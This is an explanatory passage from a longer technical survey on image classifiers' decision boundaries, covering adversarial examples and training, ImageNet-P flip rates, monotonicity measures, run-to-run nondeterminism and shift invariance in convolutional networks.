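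The training data largely determine which directions are sensitive. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) trained a network on artificial data with 100 dimensions, where only one direction carried information about the label. The median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along that direction and 12.4 when the search excluded that direction.

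They then separated changes to real images into coarse patterns and fine detail. For networks trained on ImageNet, the boundary was much closer for changes to coarse patterns. To check whether the data or the design of the network caused this, they swapped the coarse and fine parts of every training image and trained again. The boundary was now closer for changes to fine detail, so the data were responsible.

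Networks trained on CIFAR-10 were sensitive to both coarse patterns and fine detail. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a network on images with the fine detail removed, it became insensitive to that detail, and its accuracy on the original photographs fell by only about 3 percentage points. The ordinary network classified only 27% of the filtered photographs correctly, so its scores depended heavily on detail that people hardly need. This is one way a clear image can lie near the boundary, because a perturbation can alter information that the network uses without changing what people recognize in the image.

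Ordinary training doesn't move the boundary away from the images either. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) used DeepFool to track the average distance from images to the boundary while networks trained on small greyscale images of handwritten digits and clothing. The distance rose after the first pass through the training data and then fell, even late in training when the error rate barely changed. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because the distance also fell while accuracy on new images was still improving. Wrongly classified images were much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, although the networks' confidence was usually high for both.

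### Whether sensitivity is unavoidable

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, argue that every image classifier has this problem, however it works. Their theorem is about all the images that a given format allows. The class of a label is the set of all images that get that label, and the theorem applies to any class that contains at most half of all possible images. It sets a limit on how many channel values (the red, green or blue value of one pixel) an attacker may need to change. For images of n by n pixels with h colour channels, the limit is

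2 + n × √((h/2) × ln(2/r)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The share of the class whose label survives every change of this size must be smaller than r.

For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, n is 224 and h is 3. If r is 1%, the square root is about 2.82 and the limit is about 633. So for more than 99% of the images in the class, some change to at most 633 of the 150,528 channel values alters the label.

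The proof works by counting. Suppose that at least 1% of the images in the class would stay in it after any change to 633 values. Then every image within 633 changes of that 1% would also have to be in the class. But in a space with so many dimensions, there are more than 100 times as many images within that distance of the 1% as in the 1% itself, so the class would have to be larger than itself, which is impossible.

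A change to 633 values is small by count, at only 0.4% of the image, but it can be easy to see because the theorem allows each value to change by any amount. It is enough to recolour 211 whole pixels and draw a line almost all the way across the picture, which anyone would notice. Dai and Gifford similarly note that people recognise objects in line drawings, which change few pixels but add a lot of meaning.

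They also derive a limit on the length of the change. For the same image and the same 99%, the limit is about 6.3 if each value ranges from 0 to 1 in 255 steps. A change of that length spread evenly over the image is about four steps per value, which is hard to see. It could also turn 13 pixels from black to white if it were concentrated in one place. The theorem doesn't specify which form the change takes. It also gives no useful limit on the largest change to any single value, so it doesn't rule out a classifier whose labels stay the same after a small change to every value.

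Real networks are much more sensitive than the theorem requires. A photograph whose values are around 0.5 has a length of about 194. The average change DeepFool found for GoogLeNet was 0.19% of an image's length, which is less than 0.4 for such a photograph. The comparison is rough, but 0.4 is far below the theorem's 6.3. The theorem also counts all possible images, nearly all of which look like static. Photographs are such a tiny fraction of these that every photograph in a class could belong to the 1% that the theorem leaves out.

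The theorem applies to people too. Dai and Gifford imagine a person who labels images on a screen but leaves static unlabelled, while a computer repeats the person's earlier answer whenever an image reappears. Together they form a classifier, so by the theorem small changes can turn most of their labelled images into unlabelled ones. If a small change alters what people see, a good classifier should change its label as well. A classifier can also be very stable without being useful. One that checks only whether an image's total brightness is above half the maximum comes within a constant factor of the theoretical limit on stability. The theorem shows that no classifier with several substantial classes can be stable under every small change, but it doesn't show that clear photographs must have adversarial examples.

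### Adversarial training and its cost

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training. This method repeatedly alters images to fool the current version of the network, then trains the network on the altered images with their original labels. When Mickisch and colleagues replaced half of the training images with altered ones, the boundary stayed much further from the images than it did with ordinary training. For handwritten digits, the average distance was nearly twice as large.

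Adversarial training can make a network less accurate on ordinary images by causing it to lose useful information. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that the training increased the distance to the boundary most for changes to fine detail, although the training perturbations consisted mostly of coarse patterns. The CIFAR-10 network largely stopped using fine detail that had helped it tell the labels apart.

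*Does simple trump complex?* (2025) notes that a network may also learn to resist only the kind of attack used in its training. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports an extreme example, in which networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a fast, one-step attack classified 85% of unaltered images correctly but none under a stronger test. The usual test is AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. Accuracy under attack is the share of images that a network still classifies correctly after all four, and it is an upper estimate because a better attack might change more labels.

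RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained networks on RobustBench with ordinary ones. The table shows results for the most robust network in each category, followed by two comparisons with ordinary training. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes.

| Images and limit on the attack | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary network | Average loss against the same design |
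|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

The best ordinary networks often differ in design from the most robust ones, so adversarial training doesn't account for the whole gap in accuracy between them. The last column is a fairer measure of the accuracy lost to adversarial training. It is an average over all the listed networks for which Bunzel could find the accuracy of an ordinary network with exactly the same design. This comparison is still approximate, because the figures for ordinary networks come from published sources.

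All four records date from 2024, and the leaderboard had no newer entries as of July 2026. Networks not listed there may have done better since. On these figures, an attack too faint for most people to notice lowers the accuracy of the most robust ImageNet network by about 17 percentage points.

Attacks with larger limits are harder to defend against. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, the method that did best under AutoAttack reached 76% accuracy against it with a limit of 2/255 and 42% with 8/255. Its accuracy on unaltered images also fell, from 89% to 80%.

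### When a label is too stable

Adversarial training assumes that the correct label stays the same within the permitted distance of the original input. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied cases where this is false in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They altered handwritten digits until people read a different digit, then checked whether the classifiers' labels changed too. In one case, they turned a 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels, but overly stable classifiers still labelled it 3, a failure the paper calls excessive invariance.

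Researchers altered images of digits so that people would see a different digit. Their automatic method searched for the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and then made the original more like it. They also altered some images by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. When each pixel could change by at most 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, the automatic method succeeded for 37% of images and the manual one for 88%.

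One of the classifiers was mathematically guaranteed to keep its original, correct label for 87% of the test images after any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On 100 automatically altered digits within this limit, its label matched the original digit 96% of the time but matched people's new answers only 63% of the time. On the images altered by hand, it agreed with people only 12% of the time. The proof is sound, but the classifier can still make an error by keeping the label 3 when the digit has become a 5.

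The problem also appears with limits below 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues found that even classifiers trained to withstand changes of less than 0.1 agreed with people less often on the altered digits than an undefended classifier did. The difference was largest for successful alterations of up to 0.3 per pixel. The undefended classifier agreed with people on 33% of them, while one adversarially trained for exactly that limit agreed on none, though there were few such images.

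Ordinary tests missed the problem because the digits in the collection are tidy and centred, with few in-between shapes. A crude feature can therefore work well on them. For instance, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8, and small changes to each pixel don't change that number much. Training on shifted and rotated digits reduced the problem, but classifiers trained to withstand large changes still did worse than the undefended one.

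A better choice of limit can't fully solve this, because no single limit suits every image. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, then added random noise to the original. The noise had the same length as the replacement, but people couldn't see it. If a classifier's label stays the same under every change of that length, it will still be "goldfinch" when the bird is gone. A smaller limit leaves the classifier unprotected against some changes that people can't see. A distance measure that always matched human judgement would avoid the dilemma, but they prove that building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because one could use it to label any image correctly by finding the nearest labelled example.

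The evidence for excessive invariance comes mainly from handwritten digits. The problem may be much smaller at the RobustBench limit of 8/255, which lets each pixel value change by only about 0.03. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 32/255 are excessively invariant, because changes of that size can make one category look like another.

### How adversarial examples and borderline cases differ

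An adversarial example is usually a clear image that has been deliberately altered to cross one model's decision boundary, and another model may still label it correctly. A borderline case, by contrast, is unclear to people, regardless of which model labels it.

A borderline image and a clear image that the model classifies unstably can both lie close to the decision boundary, so distance alone can't tell them apart. Telling them apart requires showing people the image before and after the noise or attack is added. If people agree on the same label for both versions, the model should give that label to both. If they agree on a new label for the second version, the model should switch to the new label. If they hesitate or disagree, the image is a borderline case.

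An attack can also produce a borderline case. Some of the digits that Tramèr and colleagues altered no longer looked like the original but didn't clearly look like another digit either, and fewer than 70% of people agreed on any one answer. Attackers can exploit existing borderline cases too. If people hesitate over an image and it lies near the model's boundary, an attacker can choose its label by changing it slightly, and nobody can show that the new label is wrong. Similarly, someone whose comment only arguably breaks a forum's rules could reword it until an automatic moderator accepts it.

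Adversarial training trains the network to keep the same label for any change to a training image within a set limit, whether the image is clear or borderline. This is usually right for a clear photograph of a cat. But changes within the same limit may turn a borderline image into one that most people would label differently, and the network then learns to mislabel it.

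## How to build and score an ordered sequence of near-identical inputs

Comparing an image with one altered version shows whether that change flips the label. An ordered sequence covers many small changes along one scale, so it also shows where the label flips, how often, and whether it flips back.

### Building the sequence

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose one scale and its two ends. The scale can be any quantity with a known order, such as the brightness of a photograph or the amount of money at stake in a question to a language model. The tester should fix the ends before seeing any labels. Otherwise it is easy to leave out the part of the scale where the classifier does badly.
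2. Set the step size. Neighbouring inputs should look the same to people but still differ in the file. An ordinary digital image stores each value in 256 levels, so brightening it by less than half a level changes nothing after rounding. If the steps are too large, the sequence can skip a short stretch where the label changes and changes back.
3. Check that nothing else varies. Rotating a photograph leaves empty corners, for example. Rotating each image from the previous one also adds a little blur every time, because the computer has to estimate new pixel values, so it is better to rotate the original by each angle. If some other feature can't stay fixed, such as the wording of a question, the tester can run the whole sequence again with different wording.
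4. Decide whether the correct label changes. Brightening a photograph of a cat gives a same-label sequence, but only until the picture is so white that people can't make out the cat. A few people should label the ends and some inputs in between, and a same-label sequence should stop before they begin to hesitate.
5. Run each input several times, in random order. The repeats show how often the label changes when the input doesn't. Random order keeps slow changes, such as the load on a shared computer, from lining up with the scale. A language model should get each input in a fresh conversation, so that its earlier answers can't influence later ones.
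6. Count the flips and compare them with the ideal number, which is zero for a same-label sequence and one for a category-crossing sequence.

### What pairs of inputs miss

Suppose two classifiers label 31 versions of a photograph of a cat, each slightly brighter than the last. The first classifier labels versions 1 to 16 "cat" and the other 15 "fox". The second labels the odd-numbered versions "cat" and the even-numbered ones "fox". If the tester only compares each brighter version with the original, both classifiers get the same score, because each changes its label for 15 of the 30 brighter versions.

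Reading the labels in order shows how the two classifiers differ. The first classifier's label flips once, and the second's flips 30 times. The first has trouble with very bright pictures, so a user could avoid the problem by darkening them. Adjusting the brightness would not help with the second, because every small change alters its label.

A tester could instead compare neighbouring versions from many photographs. This would detect the frequent flips, but it wouldn't show how they are distributed across sequences. A hundred flips in 100 sequences may mean one flip in each sequence, or ten flips in each of ten sequences and none in the rest. The second pattern would suggest that a few sequences cross the decision boundary repeatedly, because they run almost parallel to it or pass through a region where it is folded.

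### ImageNet-P and the flip probability

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-P, a large collection of such sequences. They started from the photographs in ImageNet's validation set and applied ten kinds of perturbation: two kinds of noise, two kinds of blur, snow, brightness, shifting, rotation, tilting and rescaling. Each sequence has just over 30 frames. Except in the noise sequences, each frame slightly alters the one before. In the shifting sequences, for example, the picture moves sideways one pixel per frame. The steps are small enough that the last frame is still a clear picture of the same object, so the correct label stays the same throughout.

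Hendrycks and Dietterich measure the flip probability, which is the share of neighbouring frames with different labels. For m sequences of n frames each, it is

flip probability = total number of flips / (m × (n − 1)),

because n frames form n − 1 neighbouring pairs. One flip in a single sequence of 31 frames gives 1/30, or about 3.3%. Five flips give 5/30, which is 1/6. The ideal value for ImageNet-P is zero, so even the single flip is a fault. In a 31-image morph from cat to dog, by contrast, 1/30 would be the best possible score.

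The formula doesn't use the correct label, so testers need to report accuracy as well. The value also depends on the step size. If the same range takes 61 frames instead of 31, a single flip gives 1/60 instead of 1/30, although the classifier is no more stable. The number of flips over a fixed range is easier to compare between tests, though finer steps can uncover additional flips. Hendrycks and Dietterich suggest making the test harder by comparing each frame with the one two places ahead, which in effect doubles the step size.

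The noise sequences need a different rule because each noisy frame is a separate alteration of the original photograph, so frame 12 is no more similar to frame 13 than to frame 30. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore compare every noisy frame with the clean first frame. Suppose a network labels the clean photograph "cat" and all 30 noisy frames "fox". Comparing neighbours would give a label change in 1 of 30 comparisons, but comparing each noisy frame with the first gives 30 of 30. Each noise sequence is effectively a set of pairs, so it can't show where on a scale a label flips.

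Some perturbations flip labels much more often than others. Hendrycks and Dietterich used AlexNet, a network from 2012, as a baseline. Its flip probability was 4.9% for brightness but 30.1% for shot noise, the graininess caused by the random arrival of light. The two kinds of noise and rescaling would account for more than half of AlexNet's simple average. To give each perturbation a similar weight, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's flip probability for each one by AlexNet's. The mean flip rate is the average of the ten ratios, so AlexNet's is 100%.

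The table shows the results for ResNet-50, another standard image network. The third column is calculated from the first two. The last column is the third multiplied by 30, which gives the average number of flips in a 31-frame sequence or, for noise, the average number of the 30 noisy frames that have a changed label.

| Perturbation | AlexNet, flip probability | ResNet-50, ratio to AlexNet | ResNet-50, flip probability | Flips per 30 comparisons |
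|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 4.9% | 62% | 3.0% | 0.9 |
| Zoom blur | 5.9% | 72% | 4.3% | 1.3 |
| Tilting | 7.1% | 57% | 4.0% | 1.2 |
| Motion blur | 9.3% | 64% | 6.0% | 1.8 |
| Shifting | 11.0% | 44% | 4.8% | 1.5 |
| Snow | 11.9% | 63% | 7.5% | 2.3 |
| Rotation | 13.1% | 52% | 6.8% | 2.0 |
| Rescaling | 23.5% | 48% | 11.3% | 3.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 23.7% | 59% | 14.0% | 4.2 |
| Shot noise | 30.1% | 58% | 17.4% | 5.2 |

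ResNet-50's mean flip rate of 58% means that its label flips a little over half as often as AlexNet's, not that it flips at 58% of the steps. Ideally the label would never flip, but it still flipped about once in an average brightness sequence and more than three times in an average rescaling sequence.

The most stable network in the 2019 comparison, ResNeXt-101, had a mean flip rate of 43.2%. More accurate networks weren't always more stable. SqueezeNet, a network designed to be small, was slightly more accurate than AlexNet on ordinary photographs, but its mean flip rate was 112.6%.

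Later networks did much better. Orhan (2019), in *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, tested networks first trained on about a billion Instagram photographs. With the same design, this training lowered the mean flip rate from 46.1% to 38.8%, and the largest network reached 27.8%. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, measured 19.5% for VOLO-D5 and 14.5% for BEiTv2-L. Their ResNet-50 scored 48.1%, compared with 58% for the 2019 version. It was also about four percentage points more accurate, so the difference is probably due to training. Size alone doesn't explain the progress. A network with 937 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored 51.4%, while one with 26 million that had learned to imitate a larger network scored 33.4%.

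The top label can stay the same while the labels below it change. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also measure how much the five highest-ranked labels change places between frames, again relative to AlexNet. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the network MaxViT-L had a mean flip rate of 24.6%, but its top-five lists changed 85% as much as AlexNet's. These changes matter for programs that show users several suggestions.

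A decision boundary can be close in some directions even when the flip rate is low. Orhan ran step-by-step attacks on the largest Instagram-trained network, which classified 29.7% of the images correctly after 10 steps and none after 50. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that adversarial logit pairing, a defence that other researchers had already defeated, still reduced flips by 41% on a version of ImageNet-P with smaller images. Flip tests and attacks can therefore each miss what the other detects.

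Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so their results are not independent. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) note this about CIFAR-10-P, a similar collection with smaller images, in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*. A hundred sequences of 31 frames each contain 3,000 pairs of neighbouring frames, but these provide much less information than 3,000 unrelated pairs. To measure the uncertainty of a flip probability, a tester can repeatedly draw whole sequences at random, with replacement, and see how much the estimate varies.

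### Where a label changes and how sharply

In a category-crossing sequence, a single flip at image 4 gives the same flip probability as one at image 58, so the tester also needs to report the crossing point. If a classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, the crossing point is halfway between the two images where its label flips. For the classifier that changes from "cat" to "dog" between images 57 and 58, the crossing point is 57.5.

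If the answers vary between runs, the tester can record how often the model answers "dog" for each image and fit an S-shaped curve to these rates. Psychologists call this a psychometric curve when they use it for people's responses. A common form is

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − c))),

where x is the image number, p(x) is the fitted rate of "dog" answers, c is the crossing point and k sets the steepness. At x = c the rate is exactly one half and the slope of the curve is k/4. With c = 57.5 and k = 0.5, the fitted rate is 22% at image 55 and 78% at image 60. The rise from 25% to 75% takes about 4 images. With k = 0.1 it takes about 22 images.

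For an ordinary image classifier, repeated runs usually give rates of only 0 or 1, so the fitted curve becomes a vertical step. The tester can use the classifier's probability for "dog" instead. With only two labels, the standard formula for turning scores into probabilities has the same S-shape, and k is how much the gap between the two scores changes from one image to the next. In the cat and dog example, the score for "dog" goes from 0.1 below the score for "cat" at image 57 to 0.1 above it at image 58, so k is 0.2. The slope is then 0.05, which means the probability of "dog" rises by about 5 percentage points between the two images. This slope measures how quickly the scores change, not how often the label varies across repeated runs.

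Averaging several sequences before fitting a curve can make sharp flips look gradual. Suppose each of ten morphs flips once, sharply, to "dog", but at different points ranging from image 35 to image 80. The average rate of "dog" answers rises gradually over those 45 images, although no single morph changes gradually. Fitting a separate curve to each sequence avoids this.

A curve of this kind also rises or falls throughout, so it can't represent a label that changes and then changes back. The tester therefore needs to count separately how many times the rate crosses one half. The ideal number is one, as it is for flips. Rates close to one half can produce false crossings by chance. With 20 runs per image and a true rate of one half, the standard error of the measured rate is about 11 percentage points. One remedy is to count a crossing only when the rate has gone from below 30% to above 70%,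 or the reverse.

### Measuring reversals

Counting crossings misses reversals that stay on one side of 0.5, and it treats a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 the same as a fall from 0.9 to 0.1. The monotonicity ratio uses the size of each change instead. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) defines it as N/T for a study of language models facing dilemmas with rising stakes. N is the net movement, the difference between the first and last rates, and T is the total movement, the sum of the absolute changes between neighbouring levels.

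Suppose a model answers "yes" at rates of 0.1, 0.3, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.9 on five successive levels. The sizes of the changes are 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, so the total movement is 1.6. The net movement from 0.1 to 0.9 is 0.8, so the ratio of net to total movement is 0.5. Without the fall from 0.8 to 0.4, the rates would only rise and the ratio would be 1. Rates that only fall also give a ratio of 1, so the tester has to check separately that the rates moved in the right direction.

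Random variation adds movement even where the true rate is constant. For example, measured rates of 0.50, 0.51, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.50 have a total movement of 0.06 and a net movement of zero. The ratio of net to total movement is therefore zero, as it would be if the true rate rose and fell repeatedly, but differences this small are common by chance with 500 answers per level.

Libert and colleagues correct for this by calculating how much T would exceed N on average if the true rate never changed. If a level has measured rate p and n answers, the variance of its rate is σ² = p(1 − p)/n. When nothing has really changed, the difference between two measured rates has a standard deviation of √(σ₁² + σ₂²), and its average size is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times that. Adding this up for all neighbouring levels gives the expected total movement. Subtracting the same quantity for the first and last levels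 gives the expected excess, E:

E = √(2/π) × (sum of √(σⱼ² + σⱼ₊₁²) over neighbouring levels − √(σ²_first + σ²_last)).

If T − N is no larger than E, the corrected ratio is 1. Otherwise it is N/(T − E). The excess must also be larger than the number of steps divided by n, which keeps a few odd answers from counting as a reversal when the rates are close to 0 or 1.

With 500 answers per level, E is about 0.076 for the nearly constant rates above. This is more than the observed excess of 0.06, so the corrected ratio is 1. For the rates from 0.1 to 0.9, E is about 0.069, and the correction raises the ratio only from 0.5 to 0.52. With 10 answers per level, E for these same rates would be 0.49, and the correction would raise the ratio to 0.72.

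Subtracting all of E makes the model seem more orderly than it was, because the formula for E assumes that the true rate is constant. When the true changes are large, random errors make some of them look bigger and others smaller, and these effects mostly cancel out.

The correction can also score a model too low when its rate doesn't change. If the measured rates are 0.50, 0.52, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.50, the excess is 0.08, just above E, and the ratio drops from 1 to 0. Chance often produces more movement than its average, so a low ratio means little when the excess is close to E. A safer test is to simulate many models with a constant rate and count how often their excess is at least as large as the real model's.

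### Flips when the input stays the same

Every sequence test needs a control in which the tester runs the same input repeatedly and counts how often the label changes. Without it, random variation can look like sensitivity to the scale. Suppose a language model answers "yes" 10% of the time at random, whatever the input. Two independent answers differ with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. One pass through 31 inputs has 30 adjacent pairs, so it would contain 5.4 flips on average.

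The same reasoning shows how many flips the change in the input adds. If the rate of "yes" is p for one input and q for the next, their answers differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two answers to the first input differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and two answers to the second with probability 2q(1 − q). The probability for neighbours is higher than the average of these two by (p − q)². If the rate rises from 0.5 to 0.6, for example, answers to neighbouring inputs differ 50% of the time, and repeated answers to the same input differ 49% of the time on average, so counting flips in a single pass would almost completely miss a change of 10 percentage points. For models that answer at random, it is therefore better to estimate the rate at each level and compare the rates.

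#### The order of additions

An image classifier with no deliberate randomness can still give different labels to the same input, because rounding makes its totals depend on the order of additions. If a calculator keeps only three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Most neural networks run on graphics processors (GPUs), which carry out many additions at once, and with some common settings the order varies from run to run.

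Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, measured how the order of addition changes the output of a linear classifier that sums 1,000 products. They used inputs exactly on the decision boundary, where the total should be zero. Over 1,000 identical runs, the total varied by up to about 0.9 billionths in either direction. It varied by up to 3 billionths when they tried the possible orders of addition one by one, so even 1,000 repeats didn't show the full range. Inputs further from the boundary than this range always kept their label.

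The researchers also tested networks that classify the items in Cora, a standard data set of linked scientific papers. On average, the networks classified 405 of 500 items correctly, whether or not the order of additions was fixed. The researchers then ran other calculations, chosen to push the order towards one that caused errors, on the same GPU. The average fell to 403, and for items that an attack had already altered, it fell from 316 to 303. A tester should therefore run the control on the same hardware as the sequence and under a similar load.

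#### Sampling and random seeds

Language models usually choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness they use, and a number called the seed determines the random choices. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four small language models on 876 harmful requests under 20 combinations of four temperatures and five seeds. Another language model judged whether each response refused, partly complied or fully complied. For Llama 3.1 8B, 32% of the requests got at least two different verdicts. With a different judge, the figure was 27% for this model and ranged from 18% to 28% across the four models.

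These percentages are the share of requests with at least one flip, not flip probabilities. A request counts as unstable even if only one of its 20 responses gets a different verdict, in which case two randomly chosen responses differ only 10% of the time. The percentages also depend on the number of possible verdicts. Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of requests had at least one flip with three verdicts. This fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial compliance as full compliance, and to 11.4% when he counted it as refusal.

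At temperature zero, the models always choose the highest-scoring word, but 5% to 12% of requests still got different verdicts across the five seeds. Some of these differences came from the hardware. Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the four models, produced identical text all five times for only 17.6% of requests. Others came from the judge, which gave mixed verdicts on nine of the 154 requests for which Qwen's five responses were identical. A control should therefore repeat both the model's response and the judging.

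The number of repeats a test needs depends on the temperature. For Llama, a single verdict matched the majority of all 20 92.5% of the time. The majority of three verdicts matched it 95.1% of the time, and the majority of ten 97.8%. These figures somewhat overstate the agreement, because the smaller samples are part of the majority they are compared with. At temperature zero alone, one verdict matched the majority of five 98.7% of the time, compared with 90.3% at the highest temperature. Estimating a rate takes more repeats than finding the majority. When the true rate is one half, an estimate from 100 answers still has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

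#### Retraining

Retraining the same network can also change its labels, because training starts from random values and usually presents the examples in random order. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet on ImageNet several times. Each version was about 76% accurate, but any two gave different labels to 15.2% of the test images on average. The share was 5.9% among correctly classified images and 44.8% among misclassified ones.

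They then looked for the causes by training a smaller network on CIFAR-10. Two versions disagreed on 8.0% of images when nothing was fixed and on 5.7% when both started from the same values. Fixing only the order of the examples made almost no difference. With both fixed, versions trained on CPUs were identical, but versions trained on GPUs still disagreed on 3.7% of images. Differences between GPU calculations made the networks diverge within the first 100 training steps. So rounding errors that almost never change a finished network's label can produce a noticeably different network if they occur during training.

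How far the boundary moves also depends on the network's design. *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues, 2022) maps the regions in which networks give each label. Training the same design repeatedly produced very similar maps, especially for wide networks, which have many units in each layer. Changing the design visibly altered the maps. Very narrow networks also had reproducible boundaries. Networks just large enough to fit all their training data had the least reproducible boundaries, which broke up into many small regions that differed between runs.

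Accuracy alone doesn't show how two networks differ, since they can make the same number of errors on different images. *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022) measures how much the boundary moves between training runs by the average share of inputs on which two runs disagree. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) compares the distributions of logit margins, which can differ even where the predicted labels agree.

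To find where one finished classifier switches from "cat" to "dog", a tester can run that classifier repeatedly without retraining it. To test whether one design or training method gives fewer flips than another, the tester needs several trained versions of each, because a single version may be unusually stable or unstable. When a company replaces a classifier with a retrained version, the tester should run the sequences again, even if its accuracy hasn't changed.

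## Image classifiers under shifts and rotations that should not matter

When a camera turns slightly, everything in the picture moves by a pixel or two, but a photograph of a cat still shows a cat. A series of such shifts is a same-label sequence, so the ideal number of flips is zero. Tests since 2018 have found that neither looking for the same patterns everywhere in a picture nor training on randomly shifted pictures is enough to bring image networks close to this ideal. Engineers had long expected the two together to be enough.

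### One-pixel shifts

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested six convolutional networks, in which small pattern detectors slide across the picture. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they made two versions that differed by a single pixel and compared the labels. They made the pairs in four ways:

- They cut a random square out of the photograph, then cut a second square one pixel further along the diagonal.
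- They shrank the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel.
- They did the same but filled the background with colours blended from the photograph.
- They left the small photograph in place on the black background and enlarged it by one pixel.

People can't see the difference between the two images in a pair. But five of the networks changed their labels for 5% to 14% of the cropped photographs and for 11% to 29% of those that moved on a black background. The details of training mattered as well as the design. Two versions of ResNet-50 from different software libraries changed 20% and 29% of their labels in the black-background test.

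These rates are high for a change that nobody chose in order to cause errors.

### How downsampling magnifies a shift

A detector that slides across a picture produces one number for each position, and the number is high where its pattern occurs. If the picture moves by one pixel, these numbers move by one place and their total stays the same. A network that used only layers of these detectors and then added up the final numbers would give the same scores wherever the object was.

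Most networks don't keep all these numbers. To save computation, many layers keep only every second one in each direction, which engineers call downsampling. A row of seven numbers shows what can go wrong:

1. The detector responds at exactly one position, so the row is 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. When the picture moves one pixel to the left, the row becomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. The total is 1 in both cases.
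2. The next layer keeps only the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers. It gets 0, 0, 0, 0 before the shift and 0, 1, 0, 0 after it.
3. The total is now 0 before the shift and 1 after it. As far as later layers can tell, the pattern is missing from one picture and present in the other.
4. Later layers build on these numbers and downsample again, so the difference can grow.

The sampling theorem from signal processing gives the condition for avoiding this. Regularly spaced samples preserve a signal only if there are at least two for every cycle of its fastest ripple. A layer that keeps every second number therefore preserves only patterns that take at least four positions to repeat. A spike one position wide contains much faster ripples, so the samples misrepresent it. This effect, called aliasing, also makes wheels in films appear to spin backwards. Azulay and Weiss prove that if a layer's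 outputs meet the theorem's condition, the total of the numbers it keeps doesn't depend on where the object is.

The effect of downsampling accumulates over a network's layers. By the end of InceptionResNetV2, one of the six networks, only one position in 60 remains in each direction. The design therefore guarantees identical results only for shifts by a multiple of 60 pixels both across and down, which is one in 3,600 possible shifts. Azulay and Weiss also trained simple classifiers on the outputs of intermediate layers. A one-pixel shift changed fewer than 5% of the labels when the classifier used early layers, and the share rose with depth.

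### Why training on shifted pictures isn't enough

A network could still learn to compensate for downsampling. The usual way to encourage this is data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each picture. The networks in these tests had trained on random crops, so a picture was as likely to appear in one position as in the next.

But training rewards a network only for its answers on the training pictures, so it can do well by becoming stable only for pictures like those. ImageNet's pictures are also much alike, because photographers tend to frame a subject in the same way. Almost all its photographs of Tibetan terriers, for example, are close-ups with the dog's face in the centre.

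To test this explanation, Azulay and Weiss compared each test photograph with the ten training photographs most similar to it. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of the most typical photographs, but it changed the label of the least typical ones nearly 30% of the time, even though the shifted crops were made in the same way as those used in training. Size had a similar effect. Photographs that nearly filled the frame changed label about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for those about 100 pixels across in the more modern networks.

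Adding altered pictures to the training data helped only with the kinds of alteration added. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on small, shifted pictures with a black background became more stable for such pictures but not for shifts in general. A CIFAR-10 network with no downsampling at all was perfectly stable, even for picture sizes that were not in its training data, and about as accurate as one with downsampling. This design requires too much computation for large pictures, because every layer has to process every position.

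### Blurring before downsampling

The standard way to prevent aliasing is to blur a signal before sampling it, which removes detail too fine for the samples to capture. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) showed how to add this step to existing networks. Max-pooling, a common form of downsampling, takes the larger number in each successive pair. Zhang points out that this is equivalent to taking the maximum at every position and then dropping every second result. Only the dropping causes aliasing, so the blur goes between the two steps.

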